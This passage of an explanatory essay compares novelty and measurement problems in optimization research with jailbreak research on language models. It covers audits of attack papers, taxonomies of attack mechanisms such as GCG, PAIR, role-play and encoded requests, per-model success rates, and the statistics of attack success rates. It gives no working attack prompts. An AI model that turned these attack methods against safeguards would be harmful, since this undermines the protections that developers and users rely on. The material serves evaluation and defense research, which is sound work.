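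Sörensen himself wants researchers to treat metaheuristics as collections of components that they can take apart and recombine. He singles out hybrids that use exact algorithms to solve parts of a larger problem while a heuristic guides the overall search. Work on hybrids continues, and *METAFOR* (2025) offers a software framework for hybrid metaheuristics in continuous optimization. Sörensen supports combining components only if authors describe them in standard terms and find out what each one contributes. Otherwise the result may be what Zbigniew Michalewicz and David Fogel called a "Frankenstein method", with so many operators that nobody knows which of them matter. Researchers can test this by removing components one at a time and measuring how the results change. Dropping the components that make no difference leaves a simpler method, and the tests give some understanding of why it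 works.

Studies of this kind can reveal facts that researchers miss when they only test named algorithms against each other. In 2008 Sörensen and two colleagues looked at methods for vehicle routing, the full-scale version of the delivery van's problem. They found that almost all the good ones use several kinds of small change to improve a route, so that when one kind doesn't help, another still may. Textbooks associate this technique with a single metaheuristic, variable neighborhood search, but most of the methods that use it go by other names.

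## Names and novelty in jailbreak research

Jailbreak research has also been criticized as repetitive by one of its own researchers, Javier Rando, who led the *Position* paper. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), an essay he presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, Rando writes that most new jailbreak papers look the same. He compares the field to the ImageNet competition, in which research groups spent years raising the accuracy of image classifiers on one collection of photographs. His criticism resembles the complaint about the "up-the-wall game" in optimization, but he objects that the papers add too little even when they are described correctly, and doesn't accuse anyone of hiding an old method behind new words.

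### New weaknesses and better attacks

Rando asks researchers to decide, before they start, whether they will look for a new vulnerability, which would help others understand how a model's security fails, or only build a better attack on a well-known one. He considers the second kind of work academically uninteresting. In his account, a typical paper takes models already known to be vulnerable to one method and shows that a variant succeeds 5% more often. The most common case is role-play, where people keep finding new fictional scenarios for the same trick.

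He contrasts this with research on buffer overflows, a flaw that lets an attacker write more data into a program's memory than the program set aside for it. The influential work that followed the classic article on the subject either defended against the flaw or found a fundamentally new way to exploit it, and security researchers did not write hundreds of papers on another overflow.

The comparison makes Rando's position less strict than the essay's title. He accepts that a new way to exploit a known flaw can be a major contribution if it is different enough. He treats GCG and the first attacks that used a second language model in the same way. Earlier work had already shown that changes to a prompt could defeat refusal training, but he credits these methods, which largely introduced a way of searching, with new approaches to attacking models at scale.

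In the version on ICLR Blogposts, Rando sets three tests for a jailbreak paper at a main conference:

- It should expose a vulnerability in a model or defense that its developers claim is robust, using requests that the developers' policies actually forbid.
- It should not iterate on a known vulnerability, for example with one more fictional scenario or one more encoding.
- It should explore new threats, such as those that come with agents or with models that accept images.

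The first two tests can conflict. If a developer has blocked one attack, a slightly changed version may get past the block, and a researcher can then report breaking an updated system. Rando sees little value in this, because such patches never fixed the underlying weakness. Breaking a defense is therefore informative only if the defense was meant to remove that weakness.

The essay also records replies from colleagues. Some pointed out that researchers tend to overrate the importance of their own work, so reviewers should help judge it. Rando agrees, but still expects self-examination to do some good. Others defended incremental work, saying that it brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may later lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely accepts this, but replies that the same people could often learn as much by working on a more promising problem. A third group argued that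 systems are getting harder to break. Rando attributes most of that progress to closed commercial systems with many components, and notes that someone has broken every one of them in some way.

The defense of incremental work is stronger than Rando allows, because he also describes jailbreaks as tools for evaluating safeguards. A better search for a known weakness can show that a model is less robust than an older search suggested, even if it reveals nothing new about the cause. Rando answers that the field still tests robustness with the original GCG, not its slightly improved successors. If so, the improvements have had little use as tools, though researchers may also stay with GCG because everyone else reports results with it.

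### How an audit counted new attacks

Rando argues from examples, as Sörensen did about metaheuristics, so his essay cannot show how common repetition is. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) made the largest count in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, examining 932 papers from 2023 to the first half of 2026 on attacks against language models. They had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read each paper and list every specific, named attack that works while a model is in use. This produced 6,366 mentions from 863 papers; the other 69 contained no such attack. Merging spelling variants, abbreviations and other aliases reduced the mentions to 2,521 attack groups. The groups include related threats, such as instructions hidden in a web page that an agent reads, but jailbreaks are the largest category.

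For each mention, Gemini also recorded whether the attack was new. An attack counted as novel if the paper presented it as its own contribution, but not if the paper cited or built on someone else's. Iyer and colleagues then found 33 conflicts in which several papers claimed the same attack, and 43 other suspicious claims. They checked these 76 cases by hand and corrected 33 of them. Of the corrected cases, 15 were general category labels, nine were duplicates from a single paper, five were rediscoveries without credit to the original, and four came from different attacks sharing a name.

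So a method counts as novel in the audit if its paper claimed novelty and nothing in the collection obviously contradicted the claim. Harmony search would have passed, because no earlier paper had used the name. The audit has no step like Weyland's comparison of procedures.

The results by half-year are as follows, with the last column calculated from the others:

| Period | Papers | Mentions | Claims of novelty | Share of mentions | Claims per paper |
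|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 3 | 21 | 11 | 52.4% | 3.7 |
| Late 2023 | 42 | 253 | 68 | 26.9% | 1.6 |
| Early 2024 | 74 | 528 | 101 | 19.1% | 1.4 |
| Late 2024 | 120 | 969 | 142 | 14.7% | 1.2 |
| Early 2025 | 183 | 1,397 | 235 | 16.8% | 1.3 |
| Late 2025 | 182 | 1,446 | 259 | 17.9% | 1.4 |
| Early 2026 | 259 | 1,752 | 357 | 20.4% | 1.4 |
| All | 863 | 6,366 | 1,173 | 18.4% | 1.4 |

Iyer and colleagues describe the novelty rate as settling near 18%, and conclude that about a fifth of newly reported attacks extend their classification. The figures don't support that conclusion, because the rate is calculated over all mentions of attacks, not over newly reported attacks. A paper that introduces one original attack and discusses nine older ones has a novelty rate of 10%. The rate therefore depends heavily on how many earlier attacks a paper discusses, and is a poor measure of how many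 of the attacks presented as new really are new.

The result is quite different when attack groups are the denominator, with 1,133 of the 2,521 groups (45%) keeping their novel status after the corrections. Iyer and colleagues call this an upper bound, since a false claim in a single paper goes undetected unless another paper in the collection contradicts it. The true share could be much lower, and the audit provides no way to estimate how much lower.

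The choice of denominator can even reverse a comparison. The audit separates methods of searching for attacks, such as GCG and PAIR, from types of jailbreak. Claims of novelty make up 11% of the mentions of search methods and 22% of the mentions of jailbreak types, and Iyer and colleagues infer that work on search has moved from discovery to refinement. But the search methods fall into 492 groups with 270 claims of novelty, or about 55 per 100 groups, while the jailbreak types fall into 1,350 groups with 628 claims, or about 47 per 100. Search methods have a lower rate of novelty claims per mention mainly because papers mention a few famous methods so often.

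### How accurate the classification was

After merging the names, Iyer and colleagues sorted the groups into a tree of 507 attack types, which they call leaves. Matching by name placed about 5% of the groups, and Gemini classified the rest from their descriptions. Two experts reviewed 200 of Gemini's decisions and judged 92% of them correct, with a 95% confidence interval from 87.4% to 95.0%. In 12 of the 16 errors, Gemini chose the right branch but the wrong leaf.

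Agreement was lower when a different person or model chose the leaf. The two experts separately classified 115 attacks and picked the same leaf for 70% of them. Claude Opus 4.6, given the same instructions as Gemini, matched Gemini's leaf for 63% of the 200 attacks. Both figures rise above 80% when the choices only have to fall in the same cell of a coarser, 24-cell grid. That is enough to show which broad kinds of attack researchers study most. Judging whether attacks repeat each other depends on the leaf, because a cell can hold dozens of different mechanisms, and a second classifier often chooses a different leaf.

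A separate check of 13 papers tested whether Gemini had found all the attacks in them. It had found 76 of 85 and invented none. The nine it missed were all lesser-known, so obscure work is probably somewhat underrepresented. Neither check tested whether the attacks marked as novel were new.

### Many names for one attack, many attacks with one mechanism

In the audit, GCG appears under 29 different names in 376 papers, and AutoDAN under 11 names in 259 papers. This makes the literature hard to search, and anyone who counts names will overestimate the number of attacks. But these variations aren't repackaging, because an author who writes "Greedy Coordinate Gradient" where another writes "GCG attack" isn't claiming to have invented anything. Different algorithms can also share a name, and Lin and colleagues found several called AutoDAN.

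Repackaging means that separate attacks, each presented as new, work in the same way. The audit found some places where this may have occurred. After all aliases were merged, the leaf for GCG still held 67 attack groups, 27 of which counted as novel. The leaf for attacks in which a language model repeatedly revises the prompt held 57 groups, 40 of them novel, and the leaf for evolutionary methods that use a language model held 25, 17 of them novel. In total, 60 leaves held ten or more techniques each.

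These numbers fit Rando's description of a field that produces variants, but two attacks can share a leaf and still differ. Iyer and colleagues call the crowded leaves catch-alls and recommend splitting them, with GCG divided into four narrower kinds. Particle swarm optimization also has many published variants, most of them openly presented as modifications of an existing method. The critics of metaphor-named algorithms objected to methods presented without that acknowledgment. Determining whether the 27 supposedly novel relatives of GCG give it proper credit, and how much each one changes, would require reading the individual papers.

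The number of distinct mechanisms also depends on how finely they are divided. The audit's tree has 316 leaves for jailbreaking alone. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) covers only single-prompt attacks and sorts them into 17 mechanisms. An attack with its own leaf in the finer scheme may share a familiar mechanism with many others in the coarser one. Both classifications can be right, so calling a mechanism "new" means little unless the author specifies the level of detail.

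A single label can also leave out some of the techniques an attack uses. The MLCommons scheme labels each attack by its dominant mechanism, whereas *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes jailbreaks as usually combining several basic techniques. Two attacks with different labels may therefore have more techniques in common than two with the same label.

### Old searches, new kinds of prompt

An optimization algorithm is only a search procedure, so when harmony search turned out to be an evolution strategy, its only possible contribution was its settings. A jailbreak attack has a search procedure too, but it also produces a certain kind of prompt, which may expose an unknown weakness in the target model. If a decades-old genetic algorithm leads to such a discovery, the algorithm's age hardly matters. At least one attack, in *Obscure but Effective* (2026), does use a metaphor-named algorithm,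 a search named after fruit flies.

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, classify attacks in both respects. They reimplemented 30 published attacks with the help of AI agents and labeled each by how it searches and by what they call its carrier, the form of prompt that carries the request. Counting their labels gives this distribution:

| Search procedure | Rewording | Story or role | Structured format | Disguise | Mixture |
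|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prepared prompt | 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Several random candidates | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Selection without feedback from the target | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Revision using the target's responses | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Of the 30 attacks, 16 prepare one prompt and do not search when they run, so any novelty in them must come from the prompt. Seven of the 16 disguise the request, which is close to the repeated encodings that Rando warned against. But the labels are too broad to show whether the seven exploit one weakness or several.

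Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks against ten target models, the newest from 2025, with the same requests and judge. Success depended more on the kind of prompt than on the search procedure. Average success ranged from 39.3% for rewording to 66.0% for structured formats, while across search procedures it ranged from 49.4% for selection without feedback to 60.3% for revision using the target's responses.

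These averages cannot separate the two effects, because all three attacks with structured formats use one prepared prompt, and five of the six that revise prompts using the target's responses use a story or role. The ranking also changes with the target model. On GPT-4, revising prompts succeeded 71.5% of the time and random candidates 45.0%. On GPT-5.1, revision fell to 26.8%, while random candidates reached 50.9%. Structured formats succeeded 65.2% of the time against GPT-5.1 but only 2.1% against GPT-OSS-120B, another OpenAI model. A kind of prompt can therefore expose a serious weakness in one model and almost none in another, so researchers who claim to have found a new vulnerability need to specify which models have it.

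Jailbreak researchers also tend to describe their searches in ordinary terms. *EasyJailbreak* (2024), an early software framework, divided attacks into shared parts, including selectors that choose promising prompts, mutators that change them, and constraints that discard hopeless ones. One selector is Exp3, an established algorithm for choosing among options with unknown payoffs, which appears under its usual name. Keeping the name makes a borrowed search easier to recognize than describing it in terms of harmonies or wolves.

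### What an attack adds for a defender

If the value of an attack lies in the weakness it reveals, one way to measure it is to see whether it helps to repair the model. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, do this with ten categories of attack. They use examples from a chosen set of attacks *S* to build a defense, test the defended model, and call the resulting safety score *v*(*S*). To divide the credit among the attacks, they apply the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing what a group has earned together. For *n* attacks, the value of attack *i* is

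$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

where π runs over all orders in which one could add the attacks, and *P*<sub>i</sub><sup>π</sup> is the set of attacks that come before *i* in that order. In words, φ<sub>i</sub> is the average improvement from adding attack *i*.

Suppose attacks A and B reveal the same weakness and C reveals a different one. Using A, B or both raises the safety score by 0.6, and using C always adds 0.2. A contributes 0.6 when it comes before B and nothing when it comes after, so its Shapley value, the average over all orderings, is 0.3. B also gets 0.3, and C gets 0.2. A defender who has room for two attacks and picks the two with the highest values, A and B, gains 0.6, while A and C would give 0.8. The Shapley value splits the credit between redundant attacks, but the defender can't use it to decide which of them to leave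 out.

Zhou and colleagues therefore also search directly for good combinations of attacks. On Ministral-3-8B, a small open model, the defense placed examples of attacks in the model's prompt. The score combined resistance to attack with willingness to answer harmless requests. Without any defense, it was 0.196. The two attacks with the highest attack success rate (ASR) raised it to 0.572, less than the average of 0.618 for randomly chosen pairs, while the pair selected by the search raised it to 0.854. With four attacks, ranking by ASR reached 0.861, compared with 0.940 for the set selected by the search. ASR is thus a useful but unreliable guide to what a defender needs.

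They also compared the two rankings on Llama-3-8B. The first ranked the ten categories by ASR against the undefended model. The second ranked them by the model's safety score with a defense built from each category alone, a simpler measure than the Shapley value. The rank correlation was only 0.215, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The category with the highest ASR, 62%, ranked seventh for defense, while role-play, which never succeeded against the undefended model, ranked second.

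This is suggestive, but ten categories is a small sample. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.7, which includes a fairly strong positive relation. The values also differed little, with 0.904 for the first category and 0.846 for the seventh. The study is better evidence for its method than for any particular ranking of attacks, because the scores depend on the target model, the defense and which other attacks the defender already uses.

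The method can provide evidence about novelty that a classification cannot. If a defense built from older attacks already stops a new one, and adding examples of the new attack doesn't improve the defense, the new attack probably exploits the same weakness as the older ones, even if its prompts look different. This evidence is weaker if the defended model already resists nearly every attack, because then examples of any attack could improve the defense only slightly.

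### Evidence that an attack is new

An author can claim a new search, a new vulnerability, or both, and each claim needs different evidence. A claim of a new search calls for component analysis, which matches each part of the search to earlier methods, as Camacho-Villalón and colleagues did for the wolf and bat algorithms. Lin and colleagues' scheme for dividing up attacks already provides most of the vocabulary for this analysis. If every part has an earlier match, the search contains no new idea, though the combination may still be useful.

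Ablation, the removal or replacement of single parts, shows whether the supposedly new part of an attack does anything. The simplest useful design tests every combination of the old and new search with the old and new prompts. Suppose the old search with the old kind of prompt succeeds on 20% of requests, and a new attack that changes both succeeds on 53%. If the new search with the old prompts reaches 22% and the old search with the new prompts reaches 50%, nearly all of the gain comes from the prompts. An author who reported only the 20% and the 53% could have credited the search with the whole gain.

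A higher success rate for the new prompts still doesn't prove a new vulnerability, because the prompts may exploit a known one more effectively. The author would also have to show that the prompts stop working when the feature said to cause their success is removed, that known kinds of prompt fail against the same target with comparable effort, and that the new attack still works against a defense built to cover the known weakness, not just a few examples of it. The last condition is a measurable version of Rando's first test, and it is the hardest to meet because few defenses cover a whole class of weakness.

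Small gains are particularly poor evidence of a new mechanism. Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the original code as well. The average success rate was 66.5% from the papers alone and 86.3% with the code, and for one attack the difference was 48.6 points. They concluded that the code mainly settled low-level details, such as default settings, and added no new mechanisms. They had chosen the five partly for their large gains in earlier tests, so the average difference overstates the typical effect. But if unreported details can change a success rate by 20 points, they could easily account for a 5-point lead over an older attack.

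*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) carries out much of this program for attacks that unfold over several turns of a conversation. It describes five of these attacks using the same five parts: the strategy, the way the attack writes prompts, the way it revises them, the rule for continuing or starting over, and the judge. The five attacks use only 12 different options, two or three for each part, and two of the attacks use the same option for three of the five parts. The options are broad, so two attacks that share one make the same general choice but may run different code.

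Zhang and colleagues then held judges and budgets fixed and exchanged one part at a time. The way an attack writes its prompts accounted for most of the variation in success, while revision and the rule for continuing made moderate differences. Drawing repeatedly from one fixed strategy sometimes did as well as more elaborate methods for inventing new strategies. They also combined strong parts from two of the attacks, and the new attack beat both of its sources on 19 of 21 target models. Although its parts were all known and the experiment was not designed to show a new vulnerability, the combined attack is a stronger test of a model's safeguards. Zhang and colleagues say where each part came from, so nobody has to work that out later.

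## What an attack success rate estimates

If a new attack succeeds on 65% of requests and an older one on 40%, the new attack did better in that experiment, but calling it the better attack is a stronger claim. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a position paper first presented at NeurIPS in 2025, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain the difference using the example of a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. The researchers want to know about future patients, so they use these percentages to estimate survival in a larger population. They also have to decide whether three-year survival is a good enough measure of "better", given side effects and cost. An attack success rate (ASR) is also an estimate, and comparing two attacks means comparing the quantities that their ASRs estimate.

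### Success, requests and conditions

Such a quantity has no definite value until researchers have fixed three things. Chouldechova and colleagues write them together as a probabilistic threat model, $\mathcal{M} = (s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C})$:

- The success criterion *s* returns 1 if a response really is the kind of behavior the test is about, and 0 otherwise. One can think of it as an expert's ruling on whether the response breaks a stated policy.
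- The distribution $\mathcal{D}$ specifies which harmful requests are meant and how much weight each kind has.
- The conditions $\mathcal{C}$ cover how the attack runs, including its access to the target model and its resources.

For an attack that turns a request *P* into a prompt τ(*P*) and obtains one response from the target model *L*, the quantity of interest is the probability

$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\, s(L(\tau(P));\, P) = 1 \,\right]$$

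The ASR estimates α, which nobody can observe directly, by using a judge in place of the ideal criterion *s* and a list of requests in place of the whole distribution.

An optimizer test platform such as COCO settles most of these choices in advance. Jailbreak researchers have to make their own, and many papers leave some of them unstated. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) attributes an ASR to the combination of evaluation method, attack settings and target model configuration.

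### Two conditions for a comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues' first condition, conceptual coherence, is that it must make sense to compare the two values of α. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would fail this condition, however many patients it enrolled. In jailbreak research, the usual way to fail it is to compare one attack's result from a single try with another attack's best result from many tries.

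Papers also use the label "Top-1" for different quantities. Some report the share of requests on which at least one of several prompt templates works. Others report the success rate of the single template that works on the most requests. If two templates each succeed on 50 of 100 requests, and both succeed on 20 of the same ones, the first method gives 80% and the second 50%.

Comparisons between kinds of harm can be incoherent too. A model may comply with more requests about adult content than about hate speech only because the test's adult-content requests are easier. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a novice test in one subject and a graduate test in another. The comparison would make sense if both sets of requests were samples of what users actually ask.

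The other condition is measurement validity, which requires each ASR to measure its α without systematic error. In one of their examples, two models each comply with half of all requests, and the judge is right about each model 80% of the time. The expected success rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models. Requests that are not harmful can also make an ASR invalid.

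Using the same procedure for both attacks guarantees neither condition, as the example of the judge shows. It also isn't always necessary. A test for toxic speech in Canada needs different procedures for English and French, but the results can be comparable if both follow one definition. The definition also has to be defensible. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a test that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as unsafe. Anyone could apply that test perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

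They say a comparison is meaningful only if the quantities are comparable, which is slightly too strict. Extra attempts can only raise the share of requests with at least one success. If one attack reaches 80% with one try per request and another reaches 60% with 50 tries, the comparison still shows that the first has the higher success rate at one try. The framework also doesn't apply to researchers who only want to prove that a model can be made to misbehave, because they need one convincing example rather than a rate.

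### One configuration or the whole attack

Most attacks have settings, so even a precisely defined α may describe only one version of an attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested PAIR on 100 HarmBench requests in nine configurations, combining each of PAIR's three published templates for the attacker model with one, two or three rounds of revision. Against Mistral-7B, a small open model, the best configuration succeeded on 69% of requests, and the average was 39.7%. For 88% of requests, at least one of the three templates succeeded with three rounds.

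They propose reporting two further numbers. Union coverage is the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeds. The variant sensitivity measure (VSM) shows how far the best configuration stands above the average:

$$\mathrm{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

For PAIR on Mistral-7B, the VSM is (69 − 39.7)/69, or about 0.42. A second attack, which sends requests in encoded form, was far more sensitive to its configuration. Over 36 configurations, its best rate on the same model was 81% and its mean was 15.9%, which gives a VSM of 0.80. For every request, at least one configuration succeeded.

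A real attacker who can find the best configuration can usually try the others as well, which supports reporting union coverage. One objection is that the best rate is the one to report, because a real attacker will use the best configuration. Maple and colleagues agree that the best rate is meaningful, but reply that different configurations succeed on different requests.

Both measures need careful interpretation, however. VSM depends on which configurations the researchers include, and adding poor ones raises it. Counting only the PAIR runs with three rounds gives a mean of 59% and lowers VSM to 0.14, so most of the reported sensitivity comes from including runs with fewer rounds. Union coverage gives the attacker more attempts than any single configuration does. Maple and colleagues did not run the best template three times, so the gap between 69% and 88% combines the effect of variety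 with the effect of extra attempts.

### Margins of error

Even a well-defined rate varies by chance with the requests in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. For *n* independent requests with yes-or-no results and an observed success rate *p*, the 95% margin of error is then

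$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At an attack success rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 50 requests, 10 with 100 and 7 with 200. Halving the margin takes four times as many requests.

This margin applies even if the target model always gives the same response to the same prompt, so that repeating the test would give exactly the same rate. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently on different tries, from data noise, which comes from having tested these questions and not others. Data noise remains when the answers are fixed. If one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, a different 100 questions could easily reverse the order. According to ExecutiveGov, the US standards agency NIST calls performance on a fixed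 set of questions benchmark accuracy and performance on the broader population generalized accuracy. Evaluators can ignore data noise only if they care about benchmark accuracy alone.

The formula is also less reliable for small tests and extreme rates. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with known true rates and found that with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If an attack succeeds on all 50 of 50 requests, the formula gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, which the paper recommends as one alternative, runs from about 93% to 100%. Related requests are also a problem because 20 variations on one request provide less information than 20 different requests. Miller found that accounting for such groups made the margin up to three times as wide on some reading tests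 with several questions per passage.

Choosing the best of several configurations adds a bias that the margin does not include. If nine configurations all had a true rate of 50%, and researchers tested each on its own 100 requests, the highest of the nine results would average about 57%. Retesting the winner on new requests would remove the bias.

### Comparing two attacks

Suppose that one attack succeeds on 85 of 100 requests and another on 80 of a different 100. The margins of the two rates combine into

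$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{100} + \frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{100}} \approx \pm 0.105$$

The lead is therefore 5 points, give or take 10.5. The first attack could be anywhere from about 5 points worse to 15 points better, so the result doesn't establish that the attacks differ or that they are equally good. At similar success rates, a 5-point lead would exceed its margin of error only with at least about 440 requests per attack.

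Running both attacks on the same requests can help. Wang compares this with two students' exam results. If they took exams in different years, the better score may reflect an easier exam, but if they answered the same questions, that explanation disappears. Miller's formula for paired results depends on how often the two outcomes differ. If only attack A succeeds on *b* requests and only attack B on *c*, the margin is very nearly

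$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]}$$

For example, suppose A succeeds on 170 of 200 requests and B on 160 of the same 200, again 85% against 80%. If A alone succeeds on 15 requests and B alone on 5, the margin of error on A's 5-point lead is 4.3 points, so the lead lies between 0.7 and 9.3 points. With two separate sets of 200, the same rates would have a margin of 7.4 points, and the result would be inconclusive. The smaller test would be inconclusive even with pairing. On 100 shared requests, the best case for A is that it succeeds on everything B does and on five more. If the attacks were equally good, all five disagreements would favor the same attack 6.25% of the time, which just misses the usual 5% standard.

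On a programming test with 164 questions, Wang found that pairing typically reduced the smallest detectable difference between two models from 11 points to 8. Also averaging over many answers per question reduced it to between 2 and 4. These figures come from models that tend to fail the same questions, and attacks may not fail on the same requests. With one round of revision, Maple and colleagues' three PAIR templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests, and at least one of them succeeded on 48%. If their successes had been independent, the expected figure would be 49%. For attacks with so little overlap, pairing would reduce the smallest detectable difference only slightly.

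### Noise along the evaluation pipeline

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) traces unreliable results through the whole evaluation process, from choosing requests to judging whether an attack succeeded. Common jailbreak sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful requests, and many papers use part of a set, sometimes as few as 40 requests, without explaining the selection. Researchers then have to rerun older attacks on the same requests to compare them fairly. Two common judges also gave success rates that differed by up to 25 percentage points for some attacks.

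An attack's success rate also depends on how the attack is implemented. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on 100 requests against Llama-3.1-8B, varying details that a careful researcher might reasonably set differently, such as the conversation format and the model's numerical precision. Five versions that included the model's standard opening instructions had success rates between 71% and 85%. Some of this spread may be chance, since five independent measurements of a single rate near 77% would typically span about 10 points, but all five versions used the same requests, which removes part of that noise. A second experiment, on Llama-2-7B, gives stronger evidence. An implementation that overlooked an invisible space at the start of the model's responses succeeded on 63% of requests, and a corrected one succeeded on 91%.

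Beyer and colleagues also checked a 2024 paper in which OpenAI researchers reported that the company's o1 model was better than existing models both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. They estimated from a chart that, on a public set of 250 harmless requests, o1 answered 92.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88.8%, a difference that would arise by chance about 12% of the time. They accept the paper's overall conclusion because OpenAI also tested on larger internal sets. Their calculation treats the two results as separate samples, although both models received the same requests. A paired test might have found a clear difference, but it requires the result for each request, and the chart shows only averages.

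Beyer and colleagues also present the case for small sets. Attacks such as GCG need a lot of computation, and researchers with little computing power can test ideas faster on 50 requests than on 500. A small set is enough when the effect is large. If each attack is tested on 50 separate requests, and one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 40%, the lead is 50 points with a margin of error of 16 points. The same set is too small to rank attacks that are 5 points apart.

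### Success that varies between runs

Repeating an experiment can also change its result. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, studied this with four attacks, including Best-of-N, PAIR and TAP, on five open models. One harmful verdict from the judge is usually enough for a success, but they asked for *k* verdicts and required all *k* to be "harmful". Raising *k* from one to ten lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points. For PAIR, it fell from 96% to 80%.

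Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that the usual method inflates success rates, but their own results suggest a different reading. The drop disappeared completely when they set the judge's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its words, to zero. In the most extreme case, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered an attack's rate under the ten-verdict rule from 86% to 32%. The drop therefore came from variation in the judge's verdicts, not from prompts that worked only some of the time. Requiring ten harmful verdicts out of ten is also a much stricter test than requiring one. If a judge labels a response harmful 95% of the time, the chance of ten such verdicts in a row is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. The stricter rate estimates a different quantity, and comparing it with an ordinary ASR fails the condition of conceptual coherence. Studies should therefore report the judge's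 temperature and the number of verdicts.

Monteuuis and colleagues also repeated the attacks with five random seeds, which determine a program's random choices. For most combinations of attack, model and judge, the rates differed by at most 20 percentage points between seeds, but for Best-of-N with the larger judge they differed by up to 50. This test used only ten requests, so a single changed outcome moved the rate by 10 points. The order of the attacks stayed the same across seeds, which suggests that large differences between attacks can remain detectable despite this noise. All the target models were open models with relatively weak safeguards, and the researchers leave unresolved whether commercial systems behave similarly.

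Averaging over repeated runs reduces this noise, but only up to a point. If *x* is a request's true probability of success, σ² the average variance of a single result around it, and *K* the number of runs per request, Miller's analysis gives the variance of the average success rate as

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}\right)$$

More runs per request shrink only the second term. When the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two runs per request cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and more runs can never cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining third comes from differences between requests, and only testing more requests will reduce it. For a randomized attack, each run has to repeat the whole search, because a different seed may lead to a different prompt.

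## Test problems that favor some methods

An experiment can use many test problems and have narrow margins of error but still favor the wrong method if the problems share a feature that some methods exploit without searching well. In optimization, that feature was the location of the best solution.

### Algorithms that drift toward the center

Researchers often test optimizers on mathematical functions whose best solution they know. Many of the best-known functions have their minimum where every variable is zero. The permitted values usually run equally far in both directions from zero, so the minimum lies at the center of the search space. An algorithm that tends to drift toward the center will do well on such functions even if it searches poorly.

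*A Prescription of Methodological Guidelines for Comparing Bio-inspired Optimization Algorithms* (2020) lists this among the most typical sources of bias and names moving the optimum as a common remedy. Jakub Kůdela, an optimization researcher at Brno University of Technology, described the flaw in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022 and calls it zero-bias or center bias. According to the university, he found it in seven methods over three years, and he knew of two earlier cases in which someone had noticed a discrepancy in a single publication.

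To see how the bias works, suppose the task is to find the value of *x* between −10 and 10 that minimizes *x*², starting from *x* = 8. One algorithm ignores the value of *x*² and halves its position at every step. It moves to 4, then 2, then 1, and after 20 steps it is within 0.00001 of the minimum. Another algorithm tries the points one unit to its left and right and moves to the better one, so after three steps it has only reached 5.

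Changing the function to (*x* − 3)² moves the minimum to 3. The halving algorithm visits the same positions as before, and the best of them, 4 and 2, both score 1. The other algorithm follows the scores and reaches 3 in five steps.

The bias in published algorithms is harder to see. In the grey wolf optimizer, the random noise depends on how far the candidates are from zero. The quantity that scales the noise averages 1.5 when the three leaders and the candidate are all at 3, and it is 0 when they are all at 0. The candidates can therefore settle on a minimum at zero early in the run, but around any other minimum the noise keeps scattering them until the control parameter shrinks the noise near the end.

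A developer can bias an algorithm toward zero without meaning to. If they test changes on functions whose minimum is at zero and keep the changes that lower the error, they will tend to keep those that pull candidate solutions toward zero.

### A test of 90 algorithms

Kůdela (2023), in *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use*, tested 90 algorithms from two public code collections on 13 functions, each with 30 variables. Eight of the functions have their minimum exactly at the origin, four have it close to the origin, and one has it far away. Each run could use up to 50,000 function evaluations, and Kůdela averaged the error over 20 runs. He then moved every function by 10% of its range (by 20, for a function that extends from −100 to 100 in each variable) and repeated the runs. Moving a function doesn't change its shape, so an unbiased algorithm should do about as well as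 before.

For each function, Kůdela divided the error after the move by the error before it. He combined the 13 ratios into a geometric mean:

$$R = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{13} \frac{e_i^{\text{moved}}}{e_i^{\text{original}}}\right)^{1/13}$$

A value near 1 means the move made little difference. Kůdela took any value above 10 as confirmation of center bias. He used a geometric mean to limit the influence of a single odd result. The satin bowerbird optimizer, for example, did almost 50,000 times worse on one moved function but only slightly worse on most others, and its overall ratio was 3.95.

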